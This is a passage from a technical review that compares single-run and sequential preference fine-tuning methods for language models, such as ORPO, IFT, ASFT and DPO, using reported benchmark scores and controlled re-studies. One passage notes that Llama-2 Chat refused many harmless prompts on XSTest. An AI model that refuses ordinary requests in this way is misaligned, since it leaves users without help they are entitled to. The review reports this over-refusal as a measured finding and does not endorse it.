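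The invented models A and B could be two versions of one recipe, with A trained on more refusals. Suppose a rival recipe produces a model that fulfils 8% of harmful requests and refuses 16% of harmless ones. The rival is probably worse, even though it beats A on over-refusal and B on ASR. If the first recipe's results fall on a straight line between A and B, it would reach an ASR of 8% with about 11% over-refusal.

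## Instruction-following results reported by the methods' authors

The case for training in a single run began with three 2024 papers that introduced ORPO, IFT and ASFT. In each paper, the new method ranks at or near the top. The main benchmark results all come from open models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, and the models compared differ considerably in data, starting point and tuning.

### ORPO against released assistants

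Hong and colleagues trained three base models with ORPO on UltraFeedback alone: Phi-2, Llama-2 7B and Mistral-7B. They released two versions of the Mistral model. Mistral-ORPO-α was trained on the usual UltraFeedback pairs, and Mistral-ORPO-β on a cleaned set of about 61,000 pairs. The comparison scores for existing assistants come from the official AlpacaEval leaderboard. The table gives raw win rates in per cent. The standard errors in brackets show the typical size of the chance error from testing on only 805 prompts.

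| Model | Training | AlpacaEval 1 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 Chat 7B | RLHF | 71.34 (1.59) | 4.96 (0.67) |
| Llama-2 Chat 13B | RLHF | 81.09 (1.38) | 7.70 (0.83) |
| Llama-2 7B | ORPO | 81.26 (1.37) | 9.44 (0.85) |
| Zephyr-β 7B | SFT, then DPO | 90.60 (1.03) | 10.99 (0.96) |
| Mistral-ORPO-α 7B | ORPO | 87.92 (1.14) | 11.33 (0.97) |
| Mistral-ORPO-β 7B | ORPO | 91.41 (1.15) | 12.20 (0.98) |

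Zephyr-β is the most informative comparison because Hugging Face built it from the same Mistral-7B base with the sequential recipe. Mistral-ORPO-α leads it by 0.34 points on AlpacaEval 2. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is $\sqrt{0.97^2+0.96^2} = 1.36$, four times the lead. Both models answered the same prompts, so the true standard error may be smaller, but it is unlikely to be four times smaller. On AlpacaEval 1, Zephyr-β leads Mistral-ORPO-α by 2.7 points. Mistral-ORPO-β beats Zephyr-β by 0.8 points on AlpacaEval 1 and 1.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, and both differences are also within chance error.

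The order reverses on MT-Bench. The ORPO models scored 7.23 and 7.32, while *Mistral-ORPO-β (7B)*, a KAIST AI model card from Hong and colleagues' own group, lists Zephyr-β at 7.34. Hong and colleagues write that ORPO outperforms the Zephyr series, which overstates these results. A near tie is still respectable for one training run, especially since the ORPO models were trained only on single-turn conversations and every MT-Bench question has a follow-up.

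The two recipes also differed in their data. Both used the UltraFeedback pairs, but Zephyr-β first went through SFT on UltraChat, with 200,000 dialogues according to Hua and colleagues. (Hong and colleagues give 20,000, probably a missing zero.) The UltraChat stage may have been poor preparation for AlpacaEval 2, so the comparison doesn't establish that ORPO needs much less data to reach the same quality. In Hua and colleagues' experiments, SFT on UltraChat alone gave a length-controlled win rate of 6.43%, while SFT on a smaller mixture of UltraFeedback and UltraChat answers gave 8.67%.

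Data quality mattered at least as much as the choice between one training run and two. Switching from the usual UltraFeedback pairs to the cleaned ones raised ORPO's score by 0.87 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.5 points on AlpacaEval 1. Nobody retrained Zephyr on the cleaned pairs for this comparison, so it is fairer to compare Zephyr with the α version of ORPO, which was trained on the usual pairs.

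### ORPO's best result comes from IFEval

KAIST AI's code repository lists scores on IFEval, which a program marks instead of a judge model, in per cent:

| Model | Prompt, strict | Prompt, loose | Instruction, strict | Instruction, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-β 7B | 42.3 | 45.5 | 54.9 | 57.7 |
| Mistral-ORPO-α 7B | 50.1 | 50.8 | 60.0 | 61.6 |
| Mistral-ORPO-β 7B | 52.9 | 55.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 |
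| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 44.4 | 53.4 | 54.7 | 63.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 52.1 | 57.1 | 63.4 | 68.2 |

Mistral-ORPO-α leads Zephyr-β by 4 to 8 points, depending on the score, and Mistral-ORPO-β leads it by 8.5 to 10.5. With 541 prompts, the standard error of a difference in prompt-level scores is about 3 points, so the larger gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

The comparison is weakened because its scores come from different sources. Hong and colleagues ran the ORPO models themselves and applied each model's chat template, the markup that separates the user's text from the assistant's. They copied the scores for the other three models from a tweet. Differences in template or software version could explain part of the lead. The lead is still the clearest sign in the ORPO results that a single run can beat a sequential model, and the comparison is worth repeating with one group testing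 both.

### Llama-2 Chat as an opponent

Llama-2 7B trained with ORPO also beat Llama-2 Chat 7B, Meta's RLHF version of the same base model, by 10 points on AlpacaEval 1 and 4.5 points on AlpacaEval 2, far more than chance would produce. It roughly tied with the 13B version of Llama-2 Chat on AlpacaEval 1, and its 1.7-point lead on AlpacaEval 2 could be due to chance.

Comparing the ORPO models with Llama-2 Chat on AlpacaEval doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the training data also differed. Meta used its own data, while Hong and colleagues used UltraFeedback, whose GPT-4 ratings may suit AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge. Meta also trained Llama-2 Chat for safety, which was not a goal of the ORPO training, and the 70B version refused many harmless prompts on XSTest. A model that refuses an ordinary request will normally lose that AlpacaEval comparison, so the safety training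 lowered Llama-2 Chat's score.

### The sequential baselines that Hong and colleagues trained

A cleaner test is to train both recipes on the same base model and the same pairs. Hong and colleagues did this with Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters:

| Phi-2 trained with | AlpacaEval 1 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 48.37 (1.77) | 0.11 (0.06) |
| SFT, then DPO | 50.63 (1.77) | 0.78 (0.22) |
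| ORPO | 71.80 (1.59) | 6.35 (0.74) |

ORPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2 is too large to plausibly be due to chance. Its score is equivalent to about 51 wins in 805, against 6 for the sequential model and 1 for SFT.

The second stage of the sequential baselines seems to have done almost nothing, though, which makes them a poor guide to sequential training in general. DPO raised the AlpacaEval 1 score by 2.3 points with a standard error of 2.5, so it had no detectable effect on that benchmark. By contrast, when Hua and colleagues added DPO to an SFT version of Mistral-7B, the AlpacaEval 1 score rose from 86.69% to 91.62%, and the raw AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 4.08% to 10.08%.

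The SFT row is also odd. ORPO's loss includes the SFT loss on the same chosen answers, and at Phi-2's $\lambda$ of 0.25, the comparison term would contribute only about 16% of the total loss in the worked example with the career ideas. Such a small term may have raised the AlpacaEval 1 score from 48% to 72%, but some of the gain may have come from extra passes over the data. The ORPO model had up to ten passes, with the best one chosen by evaluation loss, while the SFT model had one, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

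Hong and colleagues report that with Llama-2 7B, both SFT alone and SFT followed by DPO "yielded models with outputs that could not be evaluated", and they treat this as evidence that ORPO learns quickly from limited data. That inference is hard to accept, because ordinary SFT on tens of thousands of good answers normally gives a usable assistant, as it did for Hua and colleagues on Mistral-7B. When it doesn't, a fault in the training or generation set-up is a more likely cause than a weakness of the method. The model trained with SFT and then DPO did produce answers, since Hong and colleagues sampled its responses to 160 AlpacaEval prompts elsewhere in the paper to measure how varied they were. They don't explain why the outputs could not be evaluated.

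So the ORPO paper has one sequential baseline of its own that scored below 1% on AlpacaEval 2, and another with no score at all. Hong and colleagues published the work at the EMNLP conference in November 2024, and its abstract still rests the claim on released models such as Zephyr and Llama-2 Chat. Those models at least worked. (The paper's other controlled experiments used a reward model as the judge, on models of at most 1.3 billion parameters.)

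### IFT and its rivals on Mistral-7B

Hua and colleagues ran more of the comparisons themselves. They trained Mistral-7B directly with SFT, DPO, ORPO and IFT. They also applied each method as a second stage to a version of Mistral-7B already trained with SFT on UltraChat. The table shows win rates in per cent, and "LC" means length-controlled.

| Training | AlpacaEval 1, raw | AlpacaEval 1, LC | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, LC |
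|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 82.56 | 78.32 | 7.09 | 8.67 |
| DPO | 74.00 | 73.12 | 9.73 | 8.58 |
| ORPO | 85.14 | 76.60 | 8.82 | 12.34 |
| IFT | 85.18 | 78.78 | 9.95 | 13.27 |
| SFT, then more SFT | 86.34 | 76.98 | 4.55 | 7.14 |
| SFT, then DPO | 91.62 | 81.54 | 10.08 | 13.72 |
| SFT, then ORPO | 86.26 | 79.67 | 7.40 | 12.27 |
| SFT, then IFT | 88.37 | 81.29 | 10.26 | 14.34 |

Among the methods that start from the base model, IFT leads in every column, though by only 0.04 points in one of them. The order of the other three depends on the metric. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO without SFT beats ORPO by 0.9 points in raw win rate but trails it by 3.8 points in length-controlled win rate, so a paper that reported only one of these metrics could accurately rank either method higher. On AlpacaEval 1, plain SFT trails ORPO in raw win rate but beats it in length-controlled win rate.

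Answer length probably explains the difference between the columns. The correction lowered DPO's score from 9.73% to 8.58% and raised ORPO's from 8.82% to 12.34%, as one would expect if DPO's answers were longer than the opponent's and ORPO's were shorter. The table doesn't list answer lengths, so this remains a guess. It also doesn't give standard errors. Hong and colleagues' standard errors for similar raw scores were just under 1 point, so the raw AlpacaEval 2 scores of DPO, ORPO and IFT are too close to rank.

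DPO's raw score on AlpacaEval 1, 8.6 points behind plain SFT, confirms how weak an opponent it is without an SFT stage.

The most convincing evidence for IFT is its comparison with SFT on identical data. Changing the loss from SFT to IFT raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 8.67% to 13.27% when training started from the base model, and from 7.14% to 14.34% in the second-stage experiments. Seeing the gain in both settings makes it less likely to be an accident of one training run. The gain is much smaller on length-controlled AlpacaEval 1, where IFT leads SFT by less than half a point when both start from the base model.

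IFT's 0.9-point lead over ORPO may be partly due to its training data, which contained about twice as many different prompts as ORPO's. SFT and IFT don't use the rejected answers, so Hua and colleagues gave them 60,000 extra examples from UltraChat to equalise the number of answers.

### Where the sequential recipe stayed ahead

Hua and colleagues describe IFT from the base model as "on par with sequential recipes". That is a fair description of the AlpacaEval 2 results, where SFT followed by DPO leads by 0.13 points without length control and 0.45 with it, but not of AlpacaEval 1, where the sequential model scored 91.62% and IFT 85.18%. IFT lost to the benchmark's baseline, an old OpenAI model, on about 119 of the 805 prompts, compared with about 67 for the sequential model. Length control reduces the gap from 6.4 points to 2.8.

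The two versions of AlpacaEval may measure different things. To score well, a small model must sometimes write an answer good enough to beat GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, and rarely write one bad enough to lose to a much weaker model on AlpacaEval 1. IFT's best answers could be as good as the sequential recipe's even if it produces bad ones more often. That would matter to anyone deploying the model, but the win rates alone can't confirm it.

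IFT achieved its best length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2, 14.34%, when used as a second stage after SFT on UltraChat. This was the highest such score in the table, although the paper aims to replace sequential training. IFT also scored higher on AlpacaEval 1 after SFT than when applied directly to the base model. The SFT stage added training data, so these results don't prove that two stages are inherently better.

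### A score in the wrong column

Hua and colleagues also list AlpacaEval 2 scores copied from elsewhere for two released models, Mistral-ORPO-α (11.33%) and Zephyr-β (10.99%). They put both scores in the length-controlled column and leave the raw column blank, which is almost certainly a mistake.

Hong and colleagues give the same two numbers, 11.33% and 10.99%, as ordinary AlpacaEval 2 win rates. The *Mistral-ORPO-⍺* model card also labels 11.33% simply as "Win Rate" in its metadata. For Mistral-ORPO-β, the paper lists a raw win rate of 12.20%, while KAIST AI reports a length-controlled 14.7% from the official leaderboard. The paper's table puts all its AlpacaEval 2 scores in one column, so 11.33% and 10.99% must be raw as well.

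Hua and colleagues' replication also suggests that Zephyr-β's 10.99% is a raw score, not a length-controlled one. Their SFT-then-DPO model repeats Zephyr-β's recipe from the same SFT checkpoint, so the two should score about the same. The replication's raw score of 10.08% is closer to 10.99% than its length-controlled score of 13.72%.

With the numbers moved, Mistral-ORPO-α's raw score of 11.33% is ahead of IFT's 9.95% and is the highest of any model listed. As printed, the table makes IFT's 13.27% seem comfortably better than the released ORPO model's score. Mistral-ORPO-β's length-controlled score of 14.7% is also higher than every entry in that column, although that model had the cleaned data. IFT beat the version of ORPO that Hua and colleagues trained, but not the versions its inventors trained, at least on the scores that can be compared.

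### ASFT started from a finished assistant

*ASFT* provides the least evidence about single-process training, even though its loss was designed for it. The experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant, and continued training it on UltraFeedback. The paper's "SFT" baseline is that starting model without further training. IPO is a variant of DPO meant to reduce overfitting.

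| Benchmark | Starting model | DPO | IPO | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard win rate (%) | 21.9 | 31.8 | 29.6 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| MT-Bench, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 6.83 | 7.08 | 6.95 | 7.02 | 7.05 |
| MT-Bench, GPT-4 as judge | 7.92 | 8.03 | 7.95 | 8.01 | 8.05 |

The ASFT paper reports a 48% relative improvement over SFT on Arena-Hard, from 21.9% to 32.5%, but the ASFT model had extra training that the SFT model did not. DPO improved on SFT by nearly as much. ASFT's 0.7-point lead over DPO is small, since a win rate near 32% on the benchmark's 500 prompts has a standard error of roughly 2 points.

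On MT-Bench, DPO scores 0.03 points higher than ASFT with one judge and 0.02 points lower with the other. These gaps amount to totals of about five and three points over 160 answers, and *ASFT* says that differences this small may be random. The choice of judge also shifts every score by about a point, so the 7.05 here is not comparable with the 7.32 that GPT-4 gave Mistral-ORPO-β.

*ASFT* also reports BLEU and ROUGE, older metrics that count the word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer. After training on UltraFeedback, ASFT scored 42.4 on BLEU-4, compared with 41.0 for ORPO and 25.6 for the starting model. The paper presents this as better instruction-following, but a correct answer in different words scores badly on both metrics, and a model trained to imitate short, tidy answers could score much higher without becoming more useful.

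### How differently the papers trained the same baselines

Part of the disagreement between the papers may come from the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights:

| Paper | DPO learning rate | ORPO learning rate | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | $5\times10^{-6}$ | $8\times10^{-6}$ | DPO up to 3; ORPO up to 10, but 1 for Mistral-7B |
| Hua and colleagues | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 3 |
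| *ASFT* | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-5}$ | 2 |

DPO's learning rate varies by a factor of 20. Hong and colleagues used ten times the rate that Hua and colleagues used. This might partly explain why DPO achieved so little on Phi-2, but it can't explain why SFT alone also failed on Llama-2.

Hua and colleagues trained ORPO at one-sixteenth of the learning rate in the ORPO paper, with $\lambda$ at 0.25 instead of the 0.1 that Hong and colleagues used for Mistral-7B. Their model's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 8.82%, against 11.33% for the released ORPO model, which used the same base model and dataset. Hua and colleagues used one learning rate for every method, but losses with different gradients can need different rates, so later controlled tests tuned each method separately.

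Hua and colleagues also chose the checkpoint with the best average score for each method, apparently on the same benchmarks they reported. This inflates all the scores a little, especially for methods whose results vary a lot between checkpoints.

### Which claims the results support

| Claim | Hong and colleagues on ORPO | Hua and colleagues on IFT | *ASFT* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats SFT alone | Supported on Phi-2, against a very weak SFT model | Supported on AlpacaEval 2, barely on length-controlled AlpacaEval 1 | Not tested |
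| Beats DPO on a base model | Not tested | Supported | Not tested |
| Matches SFT followed by DPO | Close to Zephyr-β on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, ahead on IFEval, with different data | Close on AlpacaEval 2, behind on AlpacaEval 1 | Not tested |

Hong and colleagues always ran DPO after SFT, so the evidence that ORPO beats DPO on a base model comes from Hua and colleagues, who found this in three of their four columns. *ASFT* supports the more modest claim that its loss does about as well as DPO when used as an extra stage for an existing assistant.

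The evidence that single-process methods match the sequential recipe is real but limited. For ORPO, it depends on a released model that another group trained, and for IFT, it depends on one base model and one of two benchmarks. None of the papers provides similar evidence for RLHF at this scale. Hua and colleagues left out PPO, and the only RLHF models of 7 billion parameters or more in the ORPO comparison are Meta's.

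## Instruction-following results under equal data and tuning

The models in the original papers differed in training data, starting point and tuning effort. Gorbatovski et al. (ICML 2026) removed most of these differences by training Llama 3.1 8B with each method on the same data and tuning each one separately. Single-stage ORPO and ASFT performed clearly worse than SFT followed by DPO. Much of the gap seems to come from the SFT term that stays in their loss throughout training.

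### One dataset for every stage

The main experiment used only UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 preference pairs. For the SFT stage, Gorbatovski and colleagues used the chosen answers from those same pairs, so the sequential recipe used no text beyond what was in the single run.

For the single run, they tried all 24 combinations of three learning rates, four values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1.0, and one or two passes over the data. Allowing a second pass makes the comparison fairer, because the sequential recipe also goes through the data twice, once for SFT and once for preference training. For the second stage, they tried three learning rates, about a tenth of those in the single run.

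The table's scores are percentages, and "LC" means length-controlled. "Preference term only" means the final run used the loss without its SFT term.

| Starting model | Loss in the final run | AlpacaEval 2, LC | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SFT | 6.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Base | ORPO | 14.8 | 10.3 | 8.4 |
| Base | ASFT | 14.5 | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| After SFT | ORPO | 13.4 | 9.3 | 7.7 |
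| After SFT | ASFT | 11.4 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| After SFT | ORPO, preference term only | 24.1 | 17.8 | 15.3 |
| After SFT | ASFT, preference term only | 16.4 | 11.9 | 10.6 |
| After SFT | DPO | 23.4 | 20.0 | 17.5 |

The length-controlled scores have standard errors below 0.9 points, and the 95% intervals on Arena-Hard extend less than 2 points in either direction. DPO leads single-run ORPO by 8.6 points on one benchmark and 9.1 on the other, gaps far too large to result from the choice of test prompts.

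ORPO's preference term does about as well as DPO when it follows an SFT stage, so the odds ratio isn't the weak part of ORPO. It is 0.7 points ahead on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and about 2 points behind on the other two measures, and all three differences could be due to chance.

This sequential version may also take less computation. It makes one pass over the chosen answers and one over the pairs, so it processes three answers per prompt. The single run worked best with two passes over the pairs, which means processing four. Neither version needs a reference model, so at equal answer lengths the sequential one takes about a quarter less computation. It also scores 9 points higher.

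### The SFT term matters more than the extra stage

Adding an SFT stage did not improve scores on its own, as the middle rows of the table show. When Gorbatovski and colleagues added the stage and then trained with the complete ORPO loss, the model scored 13.4, slightly below the 14.8 of the single run. The same change lowered ASFT's score from 14.5 to 11.4. ORPO improved only when they also removed the SFT term from the second stage, and then it gained more than 10 points.

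The career-list example from the section on losses shows how much this removal changes the training signal. The chosen list has $P_w = 0.5$ and the rejected list has $P_l = 0.4$.

| ORPO loss | Push up on chosen answer | Push down on rejected answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0.1$ | 1.08 | 0.07 | 16 to 1 |
| $\lambda = 1.0$ | 1.80 | 0.67 | 2.7 to 1 |
| Preference term only | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.2 to 1 |

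With the SFT term included, most of each update trains the model to imitate the chosen answer. A base model needs this because it doesn't yet write like an assistant. More imitation can do little to improve a model that has just finished SFT on the same answers, and the SFT term probably keeps that model close to the behaviour that scored 6.7.

Gorbatovski and colleagues describe a search over learning rates, but not over $\lambda$, for the runs that kept the SFT term after an SFT stage. A poor choice of $\lambda$ could account for part of the 10-point difference, though probably not most of it.

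### The combination missing from the table

ORPO can be run from either starting model, with or without the SFT term. The table covers three of these four combinations, leaving out training the base model with only the preference term.

This combination is missing from the results, which matters because it would also be a single-process method. If it scored near 24, the SFT term would be the cause of ORPO's weakness, and one training run could be enough. If it scored near 10, the model would need to learn the form of an answer before learning which answers people prefer.

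Gorbatovski and colleagues ran something close to it in a later experiment on the amount of SFT data, where they also applied each preference loss to the raw base model. They report that even a little SFT improved results substantially over starting from the base model. But they used the settings that had worked best after full SFT. For ORPO this meant a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, one-twentieth of the best rate for a single run. At that rate, a base model may hardly have learned to answer at all, so the result doesn't show what a tuned run would achieve.

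The search for the single run may also have stopped too early. ORPO did best with the highest learning rate, the highest $\lambda$ and the larger number of passes that they tried, and a best result in the corner of a search often means that better settings lie outside it. Raising $\lambda$ further leads towards the missing combination, because the SFT term's share of the loss shrinks towards zero:

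$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} \;\longrightarrow\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} \quad\text{as } \lambda\to\infty.$$

(Dividing by $\lambda$ changes little in practice, since adaptive optimisers such as Adam mostly ignore the overall scale of a loss.)

The experiment shows that a constant mixture of the SFT and preference terms, as in the published ORPO and ASFT losses, does worse than using them one after the other. It doesn't show whether every single-run method would do worse. For example, a single run could start with the SFT term and fade it out halfway through. That might work well, but with one dataset it would be almost the same as SFT followed by preference training, without the pause in between.

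### What the β parameter adds

DPO has a parameter $\beta$ that controls how far apart the two answers must be before a pair stops influencing training. ORPO and ASFT lack one, so Gorbatovski and colleagues added it. For ORPO, the preference term becomes

$$\mathcal{L}^{\beta}_{\text{OR}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right),$$

which is the original at $\beta = 1$. This $\beta$ is different from $\lambda$, which only sets how much the whole term counts next to the SFT term.

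Suppose training has raised the odds ratio for a pair from 1.5 to 20. At $\beta = 1$, the weight on that pair has fallen from 0.40 to 0.05, so the pair has almost no further influence. At $\beta = 0.5$ the weight is still 0.18, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it is 0.43. With a smaller $\beta$, training therefore keeps widening the gap on pairs the model already orders correctly.

Tuning $\beta$ raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score by 3.46 points for ORPO and 8.27 for ASFT. On an easier task, summarising Reddit posts with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, tuning raised the win rate by 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 for ASFT.

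In an earlier abstract, Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gains of 3.46 and 8.27 points to the SFT stage and $\beta$ together, but in the final paper they credit $\beta$ alone. The final version must be right about ORPO, because moving its SFT term into a separate stage had already added 9.3 points.

All of these runs started from an SFT model. The study doesn't report results for single-run ORPO with a tuned $\beta$, although tuning helped the sequential version. Even with the same 3.46-point gain, single-run ORPO would reach only about 18, 5 points below DPO.

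### A small SFT stage is enough

A single run could still be worth using to save data if the SFT stage had to be large. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested whether it did by training seven SFT models on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat (about 208,000 dialogues), then applying each preference loss to all seven. With 5–10% of the dialogues, the final models reached at least 95% of their score with the full set. ORPO's best score in this setting was about 28, so it lost at most 1.5 points.

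A single run saves little data. Ten per cent of UltraChat is only about 21,000 dialogues, and the main experiment needed no separate SFT data because it used the chosen answers from UltraFeedback instead.

With less than 5% of the SFT data, DPO and IPO held up best. ASFT overtook ORPO at 3%, although it was well behind with more data. Gorbatovski and colleagues do not explain this reversal. They kept the settings they had tuned for the full SFT set, so it may be due to the tuning as much as to the loss functions.

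### Pairwise losses against pointwise losses

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight preference losses after moving every method to the sequential recipe and tuning it. Four of the losses, including ORPO's, are pairwise, meaning they depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores. They class the other four, including ASFT's, as pointwise, though Cal-DPO also contains a pairwise term. Training with each loss started from an SFT model trained on UltraChat. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled, and the "top three" column averages each loss's three best configurations.

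| Loss | Type | 3B model, AlpacaEval 2 | 8B model, AlpacaEval 2 | 8B, top three | 8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 26.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 27.1 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 27.0 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 25.7 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 17.3 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 15.1 |
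| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 20.3 | 13.5 |

On both the 8B model and Mistral-7B, every pairwise loss beats every pointwise one on both benchmarks. On the 3B model, the two groups' average AlpacaEval 2 scores differ by only half a point.

ORPO has the highest peak score on AlpacaEval 2, but that score comes from a single good configuration. Its next two configurations average about 24.4, and its top-three mean is the lowest of the pairwise losses. None of the four is clearly best on these results.

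Some prompts have higher scores than others for all of their answers. Gorbatovski and colleagues think that pointwise losses use some of a model's capacity to remove these differences, while pairwise losses leave them in place. They tested this on tiny networks with one to eight hidden units and 2,000 invented prompts, each with two answers. When they added a bonus to both answers' scores on half of the prompts, pairwise training ordered the answers more accurately than pointwise training in networks with about three units. The gap was unclear in the smallest networks and disappeared in the larger ones. Pointwise training also removed more of the bonus from the networks' own scores, as the explanation predicts. Without the bonus, all the losses did equally well. These results match the pattern in the Llama models, although a three-unit network is very different from an 8-billion-parameter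 one.

A cleaner test kept the formula for scoring an answer fixed and changed only whether the loss was pairwise or pointwise. With the formula from a method called AlphaPO, Qwen 2.5 14B solved 31.6% of a set of mathematics problems after pairwise training and 29.2% after pointwise training. The 7B version solved almost the same share with either loss.

Pairwise losses had almost no advantage in the single runs, where ORPO scored 14.8 and ASFT 14.5. The SFT term dominates both losses, so the form of the remaining term seems to make little difference.

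### Skipping SFT with other losses

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, compared training with and without an SFT stage for four losses. Two were DPO and IPO. They also tested KTO, which learns from single answers marked as good or bad, and CPO, which adds an SFT term to a version of DPO without a reference model. They applied each loss to Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, either directly or after SFT on UltraChat, and scored the results on MT-Bench:

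| Loss | After SFT | From the base model | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.75 | 4.92 | 1.83 |
| IPO | 6.18 | 3.11 | 3.07 |
| KTO | 6.65 | 6.10 | 0.55 |
| CPO | 6.40 | 6.06 | 0.34 |

Saeidi and colleagues conclude that KTO and CPO don't require SFT. This is relevant to single-run training because CPO, like ORPO, combines an SFT term with a preference term. However, when KTO and CPO start from the base model, both score more than half a point below SFT followed by DPO. Saeidi and colleagues describe these scores as comparable to SFT alone, so the preference data added little.

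The test did not use equal data, since only the sequential models were trained on UltraChat's 200,000 dialogues. It also did not tune the methods, as every run used one learning rate, one value of $\beta$ and one pass over the data. MT-Bench is also too small to show whether differences like CPO's 0.34 are real.

The large drops for DPO and IPO are harder to dismiss. Both losses depend only on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, so the loss can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less likely. CPO's SFT term prevents that, and KTO raises the likelihood of good answers individually. ORPO's preference term is also pairwise, which is a reason to doubt that it would do well alone on a base model.

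### ORPO in the SimPO paper

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, compared their new loss with eight others, including ORPO, and tuned each one. They used UltraChat for SFT and UltraFeedback for preference training. These are their results for models that started as base models:

| Base model | Training | AlpacaEval 2, LC | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | SFT | 8.4 | 6.2 | 1.3 |
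| Mistral-7B | ORPO | 14.7 | 12.2 | 7.0 |
| Mistral-7B | SFT, then DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | SFT | 6.2 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | ORPO | 12.2 | 10.6 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | SFT, then DPO | 18.2 | 15.5 | 15.9 |

Meng and colleagues started ORPO from the same SFT models as the other methods, so the ORPO rows don't show single-process training. They report in a footnote that this worked better than starting from base models. They give no numbers for the comparison, but the later study found a difference in the same direction.

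The Mistral row doesn't fit the footnote. It almost certainly shows results for Mistral-ORPO-β, the model Hong and colleagues released, which came from one run on the cleaned UltraFeedback pairs. The row's raw win rate of 12.2% and MT-Bench score of 7.3 match the 12.20% and 7.32 they reported for that model, and its length-controlled score of 14.7% matches the model's score on the official leaderboard.

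If so, it is fairly good evidence for a single run. ORPO comes within half a point of SFT followed by DPO on AlpacaEval 2, though it trails by 3.4 points on Arena-Hard and had cleaner data. SFT followed by SimPO, a better sequential recipe that was already available, scored 21.5% on AlpacaEval 2 with length control and 16.6% on Arena-Hard.

The Llama row does appear to follow the footnote, with the complete ORPO loss after an SFT stage. Its 12.2% is close to the 13.4% that Gorbatovski and colleagues got from the same combination on Llama 3.1, and in both studies DPO is well ahead. Two groups have thus found that keeping the SFT term after an SFT stage works poorly. Meng and colleagues also tried values of $\lambda$ up to 2.0, so a modest increase in $\lambda$ doesn't seem to fix it. (They chose the sampling temperature for this model by testing DPO and then used it for every method, which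 may have favoured DPO slightly.)

### Why the founding papers came out differently

The studies report similar scores for single-run training and differ mainly on how well SFT followed by DPO can work. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, the ORPO and IFT models trained in one run from 7- and 8-billion-parameter base models all score between 12% and 15%. With base models of the same size, SFT followed by DPO scores from under 14% in the IFT paper to 26.8% in the comparison of eight losses by Gorbatovski and colleagues.

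Differences in base model don't explain the range. Meng and colleagues reached 15.1% with DPO on Mistral-7B, the base model used in the IFT paper and the best-known ORPO results. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned DPO on the same base model with the same two datasets and scored above 22%.

A likely reason is the choice of $\beta$. Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best DPO results with $\beta = 0.003$ on Llama and 0.005 on Mistral. The lowest value that Meng and colleagues tried was 0.01, and Saeidi and colleagues used 0.1 throughout. If training has raised the log-probability of a chosen answer by 50 more than that of the rejected one, the weight on that pair is below 0.01 at $\beta = 0.1$ but still 0.46 at $\beta = 0.003$. Meng and colleagues suggest that holding a model close to a weak reference may not help, and an SFT model that scores 7% or 8% is a weak reference.

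They also warned that earlier research had probably underestimated the importance of tuning and so reported baselines that were too weak. Their own DPO baseline seems to have had the same problem. SimPO led DPO by 3.8 points on Llama 3 in their study, but by only 0.8 on Llama 3.1 when Gorbatovski and colleagues ran a wider tuning search.

The same problem affects the ASFT paper, which reported ASFT slightly ahead of DPO on a finished assistant. The paper used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for DPO, ten times the best rate that Gorbatovski and colleagues found for the 8B model. In their tuned comparison, ASFT ranked last of the eight losses at that size.

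In the ORPO paper, Zephyr's different training data and the weak sequential baseline on Phi-2 also affected the comparison.

Gorbatovski and colleagues didn't test IFT or UFT. They also didn't use IFEval, where single-run ORPO had its clearest lead over a sequential model, so their results can't show whether ORPO would keep that lead with equal data and tuning.

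## Comparisons with reinforcement learning from a reward model

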